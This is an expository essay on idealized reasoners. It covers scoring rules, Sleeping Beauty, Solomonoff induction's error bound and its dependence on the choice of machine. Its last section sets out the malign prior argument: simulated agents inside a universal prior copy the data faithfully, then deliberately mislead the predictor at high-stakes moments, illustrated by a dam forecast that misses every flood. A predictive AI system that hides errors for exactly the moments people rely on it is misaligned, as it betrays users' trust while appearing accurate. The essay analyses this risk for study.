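# Optimal answers to the wrong question in idealized models of reasoning

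## What does it mean for an ideal reasoner to be optimal?

Agent foundations is a field between mathematics, philosophy and computer science that studies ideal reasoners. An ideal reasoner is a mathematical rule that turns evidence into predictions, beliefs or actions, with no limit on memory or computing time. The best-known examples cover four tasks. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts the next item of a sequence by weighing every computable explanation of the items so far. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this to an agent that must also act. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones it has not yet proved or refuted. Decision theories rank the actions available to an agent with given beliefs and preferences.

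Theorists call an ideal reasoner optimal when it meets a precise condition, its success criterion. They usually choose the criterion to capture an informal idea of good reasoning, such as that a good predictor makes few mistakes or that a good agent gets what it wants in many different surroundings. "Optimal" therefore always means "optimal by this criterion", and a proof of optimality is only as interesting as the criterion it uses. In several well-known cases, the reasoner that provably meets the criterion does something that looks like plainly bad reasoning.

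### Why study a machine that nobody can build

Computer chess is the standard example of how an ideal model can be useful. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that plays perfect chess by searching the tree of all legal continuations. The tree is finite, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move end the game in a draw, but no physical computer could search it. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, calls such a program an unbounded solution, meaning one that solves the problem given an impossibly large computer. It took another 47 years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Programmers needed new ideas to get there, such as pruning branches of the tree that cannot change the choice of move, but they already knew what computation they were trying to shorten.

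In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and correctly argued that a person must be hiding inside it. He also argued, cleverly but wrongly, that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Poe had no notion of searching a tree of moves, so he could not have written a chess program even for an infinitely fast machine.

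In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) want to do for general intelligence what Shannon did for chess. Their reason is safety. They argue that tests alone cannot justify confidence in a system smarter than its makers, because it may find strategies that nobody thought to test for. One also needs to know exactly which problem the system is meant to solve, and why this particular system should be expected to solve it. Theorists can work on specifying the problem now, but explaining why a particular system should solve it has to wait until that system exists.

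Because nobody can run the program, this method lets certain mistakes go uncaught. *Unbounded analysis* describes two of them. First, a theorist may simplify away the very thing that was puzzling. Suppose the question is how an agent could trust a successor that it builds. An agent that simulates its successor exactly has an easy answer, but only because it is bigger than the successor, and the interesting case was a successor at least as capable as its maker. Second, a theorist may give the puzzling thing a symbol and leave it unexplained, like a chess programmer who writes formulas using the "ideal goodness" of a move but never works out how to compute it. Papers that make either mistake are easy to write, which the essay treats as a warning sign.

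### Programs, environments and bets

A universal machine can run any program. A Python interpreter with unlimited memory is one example. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The choice of machine matters because a program that is short in one language can be long in another.

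A Bayesian mixture is a weighted average of hypotheses, in which weight shifts towards the hypotheses that predict well. It gives the data x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

where ν runs over the hypotheses, ν(x) is the probability of x if ν is true, and the w(ν) are the starting weights. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with weight 1/2 on each. The mixture gives heads a probability of 3/4 on the first toss. If heads comes up, the weight on the two-headed coin rises to 2/3 and the probability of another head to 5/6. Solomonoff induction is a mixture of this kind over all computable hypotheses, with more weight on shorter programs.

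In Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent and its surroundings take turns. The agent picks an action and gets back an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares an environment to a video game, which takes in button presses and puts out pixels. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, such as "go left until you hit a wall, then go right". The value of a policy in an environment is the expected total reward from following it, often with later rewards counting for less. If each pull of a slot machine's lever pays one coin with probability 0.3, the policy of pulling it ten times has a value of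 three coins.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to a reasoner, that together guarantee it a loss. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent sure of no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not, spending $1.20 to get back exactly $1. Such a loss shows that the reasoner's beliefs are incoherent only if the bets are honest. As Briggs points out in *Putting a Value on Beauty*, a bookie who secretly sells rain tickets only before dry days can make anyone lose money, because the buyers don't know the terms.

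### Several ways to be the best

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain every evening. One could require that her total error, the sum over all time of the squared gaps between her probabilities and the true chances, stay below a fixed number. Solomonoff induction has a bound of this kind, but the bound doesn't specify on which days the errors occur.

A weaker requirement is that no rival does at least as well as the forecaster in every possible climate and better in at least one. She is then undominated, or Pareto optimal. When the range of climates is wide, this requires almost nothing. If every sequence of wet and dry days is possible, a forecaster who announces certain rain every night is undominated, because any rival who one night announces a lower chance of rain does worse in the climate where it rains from then on. Leike proved a comparable result about policies, which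 has awkward consequences for AIXI.

A weather forecaster might instead be optimal in the sense that she has the lowest expected error on average, over climates weighted by some prior. AIXI is optimal in this sense, except that it maximizes expected reward instead of minimizing expected error. This kind of optimality depends heavily on the prior, and a forecaster can be optimal under one that gives almost no weight to the climate she lives in. Optimality could also mean that her forecasts converge to the true chances as the number of days goes to infinity. An asymptotic guarantee like this still allows every forecast in the first million years to be nonsense.

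An ideal reasoner might also be called optimal if nobody can make money by betting against her. The simplest version of this standard is immunity to Dutch books, which is weak. A forecaster in a desert who gives a 50 per cent chance of rain every night is immune, although anyone who noticed how rarely it rains could make a lot of money by betting against her. The logical induction criterion is stronger because it also rules out profits by bettors who learn, provided a computer could carry out their strategies efficiently.

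### The four parts of a case

The troublesome cases, which we call mismatches, all have four parts: an intuition about good reasoning, a success criterion meant to capture it, a theorem that something meets the criterion, and a behaviour of that thing which violates the intuition. *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* (Kierland and Monton, 2003) discusses a mismatch that can be worked through in a few lines.

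The intuition is that a forecaster's probabilities should come as near to the truth as her evidence allows. Let the truth be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. A natural criterion is to minimise the expected distance between her probability p and the truth. If the chance of rain is 80 per cent, that distance is

0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p,

which is smallest at p = 1. In general, unless the chance is exactly one half, the optimal forecast is always 0 or 1. So a forecaster who knows perfectly well that one such day in five stays dry will announce that rain is certain, and will be optimal in doing so. Squaring the distance cures this. The expected squared error, 0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p², is smallest at p = 0.8, and the same holds for every other chance. Statisticians call the squared error the Brier score, and they call a score proper when, like this one, it gives a forecaster no incentive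 to announce anything but what she believes.

The theorem in a mismatch is true. In the forecaster's case, the arithmetic about the distance was correct, and a better proof would not have helped. A mismatch is also different from a lack of computing power. AIXI is uncomputable, and Leike has a separate chapter on how uncomputable it is, but Shannon's program is also impractical to run, and nobody thinks it plays bad chess. If an objection would go away once the reasoner had an infinitely fast computer, it is about computing power rather than a mismatch.

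When an optimal reasoner behaves in a way that seems wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the criterion or our intuition is at fault. Poe was sure that no machine could play chess, but his mistake is no reason to redesign a chess program. Intuitions about belief and choice can also be wrong, and sometimes a theorem shows that they are. Few people would defend the forecaster who is certain of rain, but in other cases people agree on every theorem and still disagree about which is at fault, the criterion or the intuition.

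### Sleeping Beauty, scored two ways

Even a proper score does not settle everything when one reasoner holds the same belief on several occasions. The Sleeping Beauty problem is the best-known example. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this beforehand, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

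Adam Elga, whose 2000 paper made the Sleeping Beauty problem famous among philosophers, argued that Beauty's confidence in heads on waking should be 1/3. She should consider heads and tails equally likely if she learns that it is Monday, and Monday and Tuesday equally likely if she learns that the coin landed tails. The three possible awakenings are therefore equally likely, and only one of them follows heads. David Lewis argued for 1/2 the following year, because Beauty's confidence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and she learns nothing new about the coin on waking.

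Kierland and Monton asked what Beauty should believe if she only wants to be accurate. Let p be her credence (her degree of belief) in heads, the same at every awakening, since she cannot tell them apart. After heads there is one awakening, with a squared error of (1 − p)². After tails there are two, with an error of p² each. Adding up the errors over awakenings gives an expected total of

½(1 − p)² + ½(p² + p²) = ½(1 − p)² + p².

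The derivative is −(1 − p) + 2p, which is zero at p = 1/3. Suppose we average the errors within each run of the experiment instead. The expected error is then

½(1 − p)² + ½ · (p² + p²)/2 = ½(1 − p)² + ½p²,

with the derivative −(1 − p) + p, which is zero at p = 1/2.

| Credence in heads | Expected total error | Expected average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Each answer is optimal for its own score, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer one score over the other. The choice of score can matter, though. If tails led to n awakenings, the total would be lowest at 1/(n + 1), while the average would still be lowest at 1/2.

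Kierland and Monton give a rationale for each score. Someone who adds up errors thinks that Beauty should care about every occasion on which she has an opinion, and she has two if the coin lands tails. Someone who averages thinks that she should care only about the opinion she has now. Since she does not know which awakening this is, the average is her best estimate of that opinion's error. Kierland and Monton find neither rationale conclusive and hold that both credences are permissible. Groisman (2008), in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, also accepts both answers, but takes one to be about how the coin landed and the other to be about whether this awakening is a heads-awakening.

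Briggs generalised the result to any reasoner who is unsure of her place in the world. Minimising total error leads to the Thirder Rule, under which she multiplies the probability of each possible world by the number of places in it where she might be, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Minimising average error leads to the Halfer Rule, which leaves the probabilities of the worlds unchanged.

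A different criterion, such as immunity to Dutch books, might break the tie. Briggs examined a pair of bets devised by Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday a bookie offers Beauty a bet that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. At each awakening he offers another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Every bet includes a few extra cents in her favour. If she takes them all, she loses about $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails, because after tails she makes the second bet twice.

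Whether a Beauty with credence 1/2 takes all the bets depends on how she makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act that would cause the best outcome, she does, because her bet today has no effect on her bet on the other day, and taken alone it is slightly better than fair. Under evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, she refuses the second bet. Accepting now is a sure sign that she accepts at the other awakening, so she would lose $20 on tails and gain only $10 on heads. With credence 1/3, the evidential reasoner accepts a similar pair of bets that guarantees a loss, and the causal reasoner does not. Briggs argues that the choice of score also depends on the decision theory, since total error suits causal decision theorists and average error suits evidential ones. What Beauty should believe then depends on how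 she should make decisions, which is no easier to settle.

Briggs offers one independent argument for 1/3, using a variant by Michael Titelbaum. A friend rolls a die and, depending on the result, leaves Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. The colour has no bearing on the coin. Yet under the Halfer Rule, her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 once she sees, say, red paper, because she is certain to see red at some point if the coin lands tails but has only an even chance of seeing it if the coin lands heads. Under the Thirder Rule, her credence stays at 1/3.

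There are also arguments for averaging. Kierland and Monton consider the hypothesis that the world keeps splitting into billions of duplicate worlds. The reasoning behind 1/3, applied to duplicates, pushes confidence in that hypothesis towards certainty as time passes, without any evidence for it. Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, grants that accuracy alone does not settle the matter and adds the premise that rational belief should not depend on facts about personal identity over time. Averaging satisfies this premise, but adding up one's own errors does not, because the total depends on whether the second person to wake is Beauty or a perfect copy of her. The argument depends entirely on this premise, and anyone who thinks that a person has a special stake in her own later beliefs will reject it.

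Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, also averages, and reaches the unusual conclusion that the best way for Beauty to update her Sunday beliefs leaves her at 1/2 for heads, even though her evidence on waking supports 1/3. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, found that the answer 1/2 depends on details of the drug that nobody had thought important. Schwarz's rule averages over all the later moments at which Beauty's Sunday plan for updating takes effect, and those moments vary with how the drug works. If the researchers erase her memory of Monday only after tails, the rule gives 1/2. If they erase it however the coin lands, the rule gives 1/3, and if they erase her memory of every awakening, it gives 3/7. If tails brings a million awakenings and Beauty learns the date at once on all but the first two, then on Monday the rule makes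 her 99.9998 per cent sure of heads.

Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart, which restores 1/2 in all of these versions. But Ackermans doubts the repaired rule too. If Beauty is choosing on Sunday how to make her later beliefs accurate, it is hard to see why an error should count for less because she will make it twice. This is a reason to go back to adding errors instead of averaging them.

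## Does Solomonoff induction's error bound capture good prediction?

Solomonoff induction combines two old maxims. Occam's razor is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the observations, and the Greek philosopher Epicurus recommended keeping every explanation that fits. Someone who has seen the digits 01010101 might explain them as an alternating pattern, as a pattern that will change after a thousand digits, or as eight tosses of a coin. She can't rule out any of these, but would be wise to bet that the next digit is 0. The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* lists both maxims among the ingredients of Solomonoff's theory, along with Bayes's rule, which shifts weight between hypotheses, and a universal machine, which runs them.

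To define the universal prior, imagine a universal machine that gets its program from tosses of a fair coin. The machine reads and writes one bit at a time and never erases what it has written. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that its output starts with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

Here p ranges over the programs whose output starts with x, excluding any that only add bits to a shorter such program, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A particular ten-bit program has probability 1/1,024 and a particular twenty-bit program about one in a million, so short programs contribute the most. The predicted probability that x continues with a 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

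Suppose that a computable process generates the bits, possibly at random, and let K be its Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. At each step, take the gap between the predicted and the true probability that the next bit is 0, and square it. Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of these squares, over infinitely many steps, is at most

(ln 2)/2 · K ≈ 0.35 K,

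plus a constant that depends on the machine. For a process with a 100-bit program, the total comes to about 35. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the bound in this form. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give a figure twice as large because they add the squared gaps for both possible bits.

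### Why the errors add up to so little

The proof rests on a property called dominance. The universal prior is a weighted average of hypotheses, and the true process μ is one of them, with a weight of about 2^(−K). The other hypotheses can only add to the average, so for every string x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) · μ(x).

If a process has no randomness, such as a program that prints the digits of π in binary, then μ(x) is 1 for the actual sequence, and M(x) never falls below 2^(−K), however long x gets. M(x) is also at most the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the bits that actually came. If K is 100, this product never falls below 2^(−100), so the predictor can give the actual bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times. When it gives the actual bit probability p, its error is 1 − p, which is never more than −ln p, so the sum of all its errors is at most 100 ln 2, or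 about 69.

For a random process, dominance implies that ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K ln 2. The average of this logarithm over the sequences that μ generates is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The relative entropy is a sum with one term for each bit. If the true probability of a bit is p and the predicted probability is q, that bit's term is at least 2(p − q)². Twice the expected sum of squared errors is therefore at most K ln 2, which is the theorem.

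A total squared error of 35 allows, on average, about 3,500 predictions that miss the true probability by 0.1 or more over the infinite future. The theorem assumes only that the process is computable. The errors can come at any time, which matters if some of the programs contain reasoners with a motive to mislead who can choose when to do so.

### The constant can be larger than all the data

The invariance theorem limits how much the complexity K can depend on the universal machine. If U and V are both universal, U can run any program for V with an interpreter. An object's complexity on U therefore exceeds its complexity on V by at most the length of the interpreter. This length is the same for every object, but it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machines. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that if we fix two machines first, the difference in complexity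 per bit shrinks to zero as a sequence grows, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) gives a drastic example. A million coin tosses produce a string s. On an ordinary machine, the probability of s is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its program is 0. If its program starts with 1, it ignores that bit and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, but on it the probability of s is more than one half.

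For any number N, one can also build a universal machine that makes the predictor wrong N times in a row. On this machine, for every t below N, the program that consists of 10t ones and then a zero prints t zeros and then ones for ever. Any program that begins with 10N ones runs its remaining bits on an ordinary machine. Suppose the predictor sees only zeros. After t zeros, for each t below N, the hypothesis that the ones start now outweighs all the other surviving hypotheses together by at least 500 to 1, so the predictor gives a 1 a probability of over 99 per cent, and the next bit is a zero. This doesn't violate the error bound, because the shortest program for endless zeros on this machine is more than 10N bits long.

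As Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, a poor enough choice of machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large. A predictor still recovers once the data have refuted the hypotheses it gave the most weight, but an agent acting on a bad prior may never recover.

The usual reply is that any two universal priors dominate each other, and that on data from a computable process they agree more and more closely, with probability 1. *Realism about the external world* (2026) builds on this and counts as predictions of the theory only those that hold on every universal machine. One is that, after a long enough run of ones, the next bit will probably be a one. But the length required depends on the machine, and on the perverse machine above, with ones and zeros swapped, it is more than N.

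Another proposal, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), is for everyone to agree on a minimal machine as a Schelling point, an option people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Those who prefer another language can still use it, but they have to supply its interpreter as part of their background knowledge, where it is counted explicitly. This would keep the constants small, but it would not show that the agreed machine is well suited to our world.

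### The search for a natural machine

Müller looked for a principled way to choose a universal machine. His bad machine can emulate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string s to emulate the bad one. Perhaps natural machines are the ones that are easy to emulate. To make this precise, Müller defined a random walk that starts at any universal machine and gives it a random bit. After reading the bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, and the walk moves to that other machine if it is also universal. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, the shares would measure how natural the machines are and could be used as weights to average the universal priors of all machines.

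The walk has no fixed shares to settle into, because it can enter an endless series of machines and then has a positive chance of never leaving. Müller constructed this series so that each machine emulates the next with a probability that rises quickly towards 1. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, since each machine mostly emulates slightly altered copies of itself.

On some smaller sets of machines, the walk does have fixed shares. But we can swap two outputs on every machine in such a set, so that each machine prints s where it used to print a million zeros, and vice versa. The walk also has fixed shares on the new set, and nothing in the construction favours the original. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity.

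Averaging over machines with some other weights does not help either, because we would have to choose the weights instead of the machine. Young proved that a weighted average of universal priors is again a universal prior, and that every universal prior is such an average.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn induction into a formal logic. Putnam considered two requirements on a universal method of prediction: it should eventually pick up every computable pattern, and a computer should be able to carry it out. No method meets both, because for any computable predictor one can build a computable sequence on which it never does better than guessing. The sequence is built bit by bit, at each step computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and writing down a bit to which it gives one half or less. Since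 the predictor is computable, a computer can carry out every step, which makes the sequence computable too.

Solomonoff induction picks up every computable pattern, so it cannot be computable. We can still approximate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The estimates rise towards M(x), but we never know how far below it they still are.

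A prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and Sterkenburg shows that it can't be approximated even in this weak sense. If we could approximate the predicted probability of a one from below, we could write ones until the estimate passed one half, then write a zero, and repeat. This would produce a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros at places where the predictor gives a one a probability above one half, which the error bound rules out.

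Whether Putnam's argument reveals a mismatch depends on what we mean by a universal method. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) distinguishes universal reliability from universal optimality. A universally reliable method succeeds whatever process generates the data, while a universally optimal one does about as well as any other method on any data. Solomonoff induction is reliable for every computable process, and if that is all we want, the only problem is a lack of computing power.

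Optimality is attractive because it requires no assumption about how nature produces the data. A predictor's logarithmic loss is the sum of −log p over the probabilities p that it gave to the actual bits. By dominance, a mixture's loss exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most a constant, on every sequence. But if the competitors are the methods that a computer can run, the mixture of all of them is not one of them. More powerful computers don't solve this. If we also allow predictors that need a device for telling whether any given program will ever stop, someone with that device can build, for any such predictor, a sequence that defeats it, as Putnam did. Sterkenburg shows that the problem recurs at every higher level of this kind.

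### Neth's dilemma

Defenders often answer that we can use approximations, for example by running every program up to a certain length for a limited time. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that the uncomputable ideal could serve as a "gold standard" for real systems. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that this reply undermines the defenders' reply about the choice of machine, a dilemma that Sterkenburg takes up.

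Any approximation we can use is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence on which it fails forever and to which, taken as a whole, it gives probability zero. One approximation can learn a sequence that another has ruled out, and the two may go on disagreeing however much data they share. The proof that universal priors converge doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that neither prior rules out anything the other allows. Defenders therefore can't claim, about the same predictor, both that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data and that the predictor is an approximation we can run on a real computer.

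Neth doubts that a person or a computer can adopt a prior that it has no way of computing. This counts against the defense that someone's real probabilities are the ideal ones and the approximation is just a tool for reporting them. Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would make them converge, but it would also mean giving up on some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid.

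Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction gives almost no guidance. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine on which every program within the chosen limits of length and time emulates it, so the version of Solomonoff induction cut off at those limits is identical to that predictor. On a suitable machine, for example, a forecaster who announces a 90 per cent chance of rain every night counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction.

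### Does the theorem support Occam's razor?

The proof of Solomonoff's bound uses the weight 2^(−K) only to establish dominance, so any other positive weight w on the true process would also give a bound, namely ½ ln(1/w). Suppose a computer lists all the hypotheses in an arbitrary order, and we give number i on the list a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. If the true process is number one million, its weight is about one in a trillion, and the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 14. People often take the theorem to show why simple explanations predict well, but Sterkenburg concludes that the predictor is reliable because it dominates every computable hypothesis, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

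The link between probability and short programs is also weaker than it looks. According to a theorem that Sterkenburg discusses, generating the machine's program by tossing a biased coin gives the same class of universal priors as a fair coin would. If the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, the input 1111 has a probability of 66 per cent, while the shorter input 00 has a probability of 1 per cent.

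Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, but since every prior over infinitely many hypotheses has it, it can't help us choose a prior. Infinitely many positive weights with a finite sum must shrink towards zero, so every such prior favours a few hypotheses over almost all the others, and we could call those few simple. In this sense, even the prior defined by the perverse machine that keeps predicting ones favours simple hypotheses.

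Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that a common compression method can describe briefly. They suggested that the theory of Solomonoff induction might help explain why trained networks do well on new data. Sterkenburg thinks the finding is interesting but doubts the suggestion. An explanation would have to show why a bias toward such functions suits real data, but Solomonoff's theorem holds equally for priors with very different biases.

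### A predictor that fails to copy

All of this has assumed that a computable process generates the whole sequence. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked what happens if only part of it follows a rule. Consider a sequence in which every even bit copies the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary:

00 11 00 00 11 00 …

A child would soon get every second bit right, but Solomonoff induction may not. For some sequences of this form, the probability it assigns to the copied bits does not converge to 1. Hutter had asked in 2004 whether Solomonoff induction would learn to predict these bits, and experts were unable to answer for six years.

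The reason is that the universal prior M includes programs that print x and then nothing more, whether they stop or run forever. These programs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The missing part is in effect the probability that the sequence ends after x. Lattimore and colleagues constructed strings after which almost all the probability is missing.

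For any number n, the following procedure builds a string bit by bit. It starts with the empty string and tracks the estimates of M as they rise from below. Whenever adding one of the two possible next bits would give a string with an estimated probability above 2^(−n), it adds the other bit. Each addition excludes a continuation with probability above 2^(−n), so there are fewer than 2^n additions, and the string stops growing at some string z. By then neither z0 nor z1 has a probability above 2^(−n). But z itself is much more probable, because a short program can print it by following this procedure, given only n. For n = 100, specifying n takes about 13 bits. Ignoring a constant for the instructions, the probability of z is at least 2^(−13), while z0 and z1 together have at most 2^(−99). After z, the predictor therefore assigns almost all of its probability to no more bits coming.

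The last step of the construction joins such strings together for larger and larger n, with each n big enough to outweigh everything before it, and then doubles every bit. A program that prints the original string up to the end of some z and then stalls can easily be converted into one that prints the doubled string and stalls just before the copy of z's last bit. So at infinitely many places where a copied bit is due, at least a fixed share of the probability goes to the sequence ending, and the probability of the copied bit cannot approach 1.

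The result does not contradict the error bound, because the whole sequence is uncomputable. Writing it down requires knowing when each z has finished growing, and no amount of waiting can establish that. The same problem does not arise with ordinary coin tosses. Tossing a coin and writing each result twice is a process with a very short program, so the predictor learns to copy with probability 1. The troublesome sequence belongs to a set of exceptions with total probability zero.

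Still, the example shows that a predictor can meet a limit on total loss and fail on one part of the data. Consider a simple rule that gives each odd bit a probability of one half and is certain of each copy. By dominance, the predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds the rule's by at most a constant, even on this sequence, although the predictor loses at least a fixed amount on infinitely many copies. It makes up for this by predicting the odd bits, which are far from random, better than the rule does, but that doesn't help someone who cares only about the copies.

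Many practical tasks have this form. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic process that generates films is likely to be very complex, and Solomonoff's bound depends on the complexity of the films and the labels together. If the films take a billion bits to describe and the labelling rule takes a hundred, the bound is about 350 million, and most of the error could fall on the labels without exceeding it.

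### Closing the leak

Solomonoff preferred a version of the prior that closes the leak by dividing M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum, so that the two probabilities for the next bit add up to 1. Most researchers left this step out for convenience because it seldom makes a difference, but it does here. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor converges to the right answer wherever a computable rule fixes the next bit, however irregular the rest of the sequence is.

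The proof compares the programs that print the wrong bit with those that print the right one. A program that prints the wrong bit breaks the rule, and a computer can detect this, so we can cut off the output there and treat the program as one that prints a finite string and stops. Programs that print a given string and stop have the same total weight, up to a constant factor, whether the string ends in the wrong bit or the right one, because a short instruction can flip the last bit. But programs that stop after the right bit are a vanishing share of all the programs whose output begins with that string. The probability of the wrong bit therefore tends to zero relative to that of the right bit.

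It follows that even without normalisation, the predictor eventually assigns much more probability to the right copy than to the wrong one. Anyone who always predicts the more probable bit will make only finitely many mistakes on the copies. The predictor still fails the standard of convergence because it assigns probability to the sequence ending, but a user who knows that the sequence continues can correct for this.

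The repair works only for rules that determine a bit with certainty. If each copy had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the theorem would not apply. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use the theorem for an agent whose own actions are the unpredictable bits. They say it is an open question whether the result extends to the random case, and they doubt that it does.

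The 2011 proof also relied on a result that other mathematicians had shared privately, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a published version. Their own proof takes a different route and also shows how fast the errors shrink. If a rule has a program of k bits, the sum of the squared errors on the bits that the rule fixes is finite, so those errors approach zero. But their upper bound on this sum grows exponentially with k, and adding ten bits to the program multiplies it by at least a million. They do not know whether a much smaller bound is possible.

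Lattimore and colleagues had suggested that the sum of the unsquared errors might be no larger than about the complexity of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that this sum can grow without limit, even when the rule is that the bit in question is always zero. Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, for example, have an infinite sum, although their squares add up to about 1.6. The difference may not matter much in practice, because for a given rule the sum grows at most a little faster than the square of the logarithm of the sequence's length.

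The results are better for labelling tasks. If the rule runs within a fixed computable time limit, the bound on the sum of squared errors grows only a little faster than the cube of k, although the constant depends on the time limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that even the plain sum of errors stays bounded if one replaces the universal prior with a variant that takes the inputs as given and predicts only the labels.

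## Can a predictor with the best error bound still be manipulated?

Some of the programs that Solomonoff induction weighs simulate entire universes, some of which might contain intelligent life. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the inhabitants could deliberately influence the predictions. Researchers call this the malign prior argument. If it is correct, a predictor can satisfy Solomonoff's error bound and still mislead its users at moments the inhabitants choose.

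Christiano imagines people who record a sequence of bits from a camera and use the universal prior to predict the next ones before making decisions worth a lot of money. They want the prediction to come from an honest hypothesis, a program that simulates our universe and outputs what reaches the camera. A malign program simulates a different universe with simpler laws. The universal prior weights programs by length, not running time, so the simulation can run long enough for life to evolve, spread and understand its own physics. The inhabitants might then realise that a short program generates their world, and that their actions therefore affect the universal prior. If they care about other universes, they could work out which sequences people there feed into their predictors, and reproduce one of them where a simple program would read it. At first they would have to copy it faithfully, because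 one wrong bit would eliminate their program. When an important decision came up, they would write whichever bit led to the outcome they wanted.

Mark Xu (2020) argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the malign program need not be longer than the honest one, because it needs no extra instruction to start lying. The inhabitants of the universe it simulates decide when to deviate, and they exist because of that universe's laws. Xu also describes a version of the Python language in which you must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in it is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and call the built-in function that runs it. Similarly, the shortest way to generate our data might be to simulate a universe whose inhabitants generate it.

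Only a small part of the argument has been proved: every computable universe has some weight in the prior, and the error bound holds whatever the programs contain. The argument also assumes that simple universes produce life, that the inhabitants would want to interfere, and that programs containing such inhabitants outweigh programs that don't manipulate the predictor. Nobody has proved these claims, which rest on estimates.

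### Five missed floods

Suppose a dam operator gets an hourly flood forecast for ten years, 87,600 forecasts in all. Five floods come. The shortest program for the true sequence is 100 bits long. Five malign programs, of 90, 92, 94, 96 and 98 bits, are also right every hour until each misses a flood. The 90-bit program misses the first flood, the 92-bit program misses the second, and so on.

The 90-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of the honest one. If we ignore all programs outside this example, the predictor gives a 75 per cent probability to no flood just before the first flood. That flood eliminates the 90-bit program, but the 92-bit program now has the most weight, and the predictor makes the same mistake at the second flood. Before each of the five floods, it gives between 75 and 80 per cent to no flood. It is right about all the remaining hours in the ten years.

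The predictor's squared errors total about 2.9, below the bound of 35. Another predictor whose forecasts were off by 0.02 every hour would have a total squared error of 35, twelve times as much, but would never miss a flood.

The bound on logarithmic loss also doesn't account for how much harm a wrong prediction does, and neither does the limit on the number of wrong predictions that *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives for deterministic sequences. The malign prior would then be a mismatch between intuition and criterion. The intuition was that a good predictor can be relied on, but a predictor can meet the criterion even if all its errors come when someone is relying on it.

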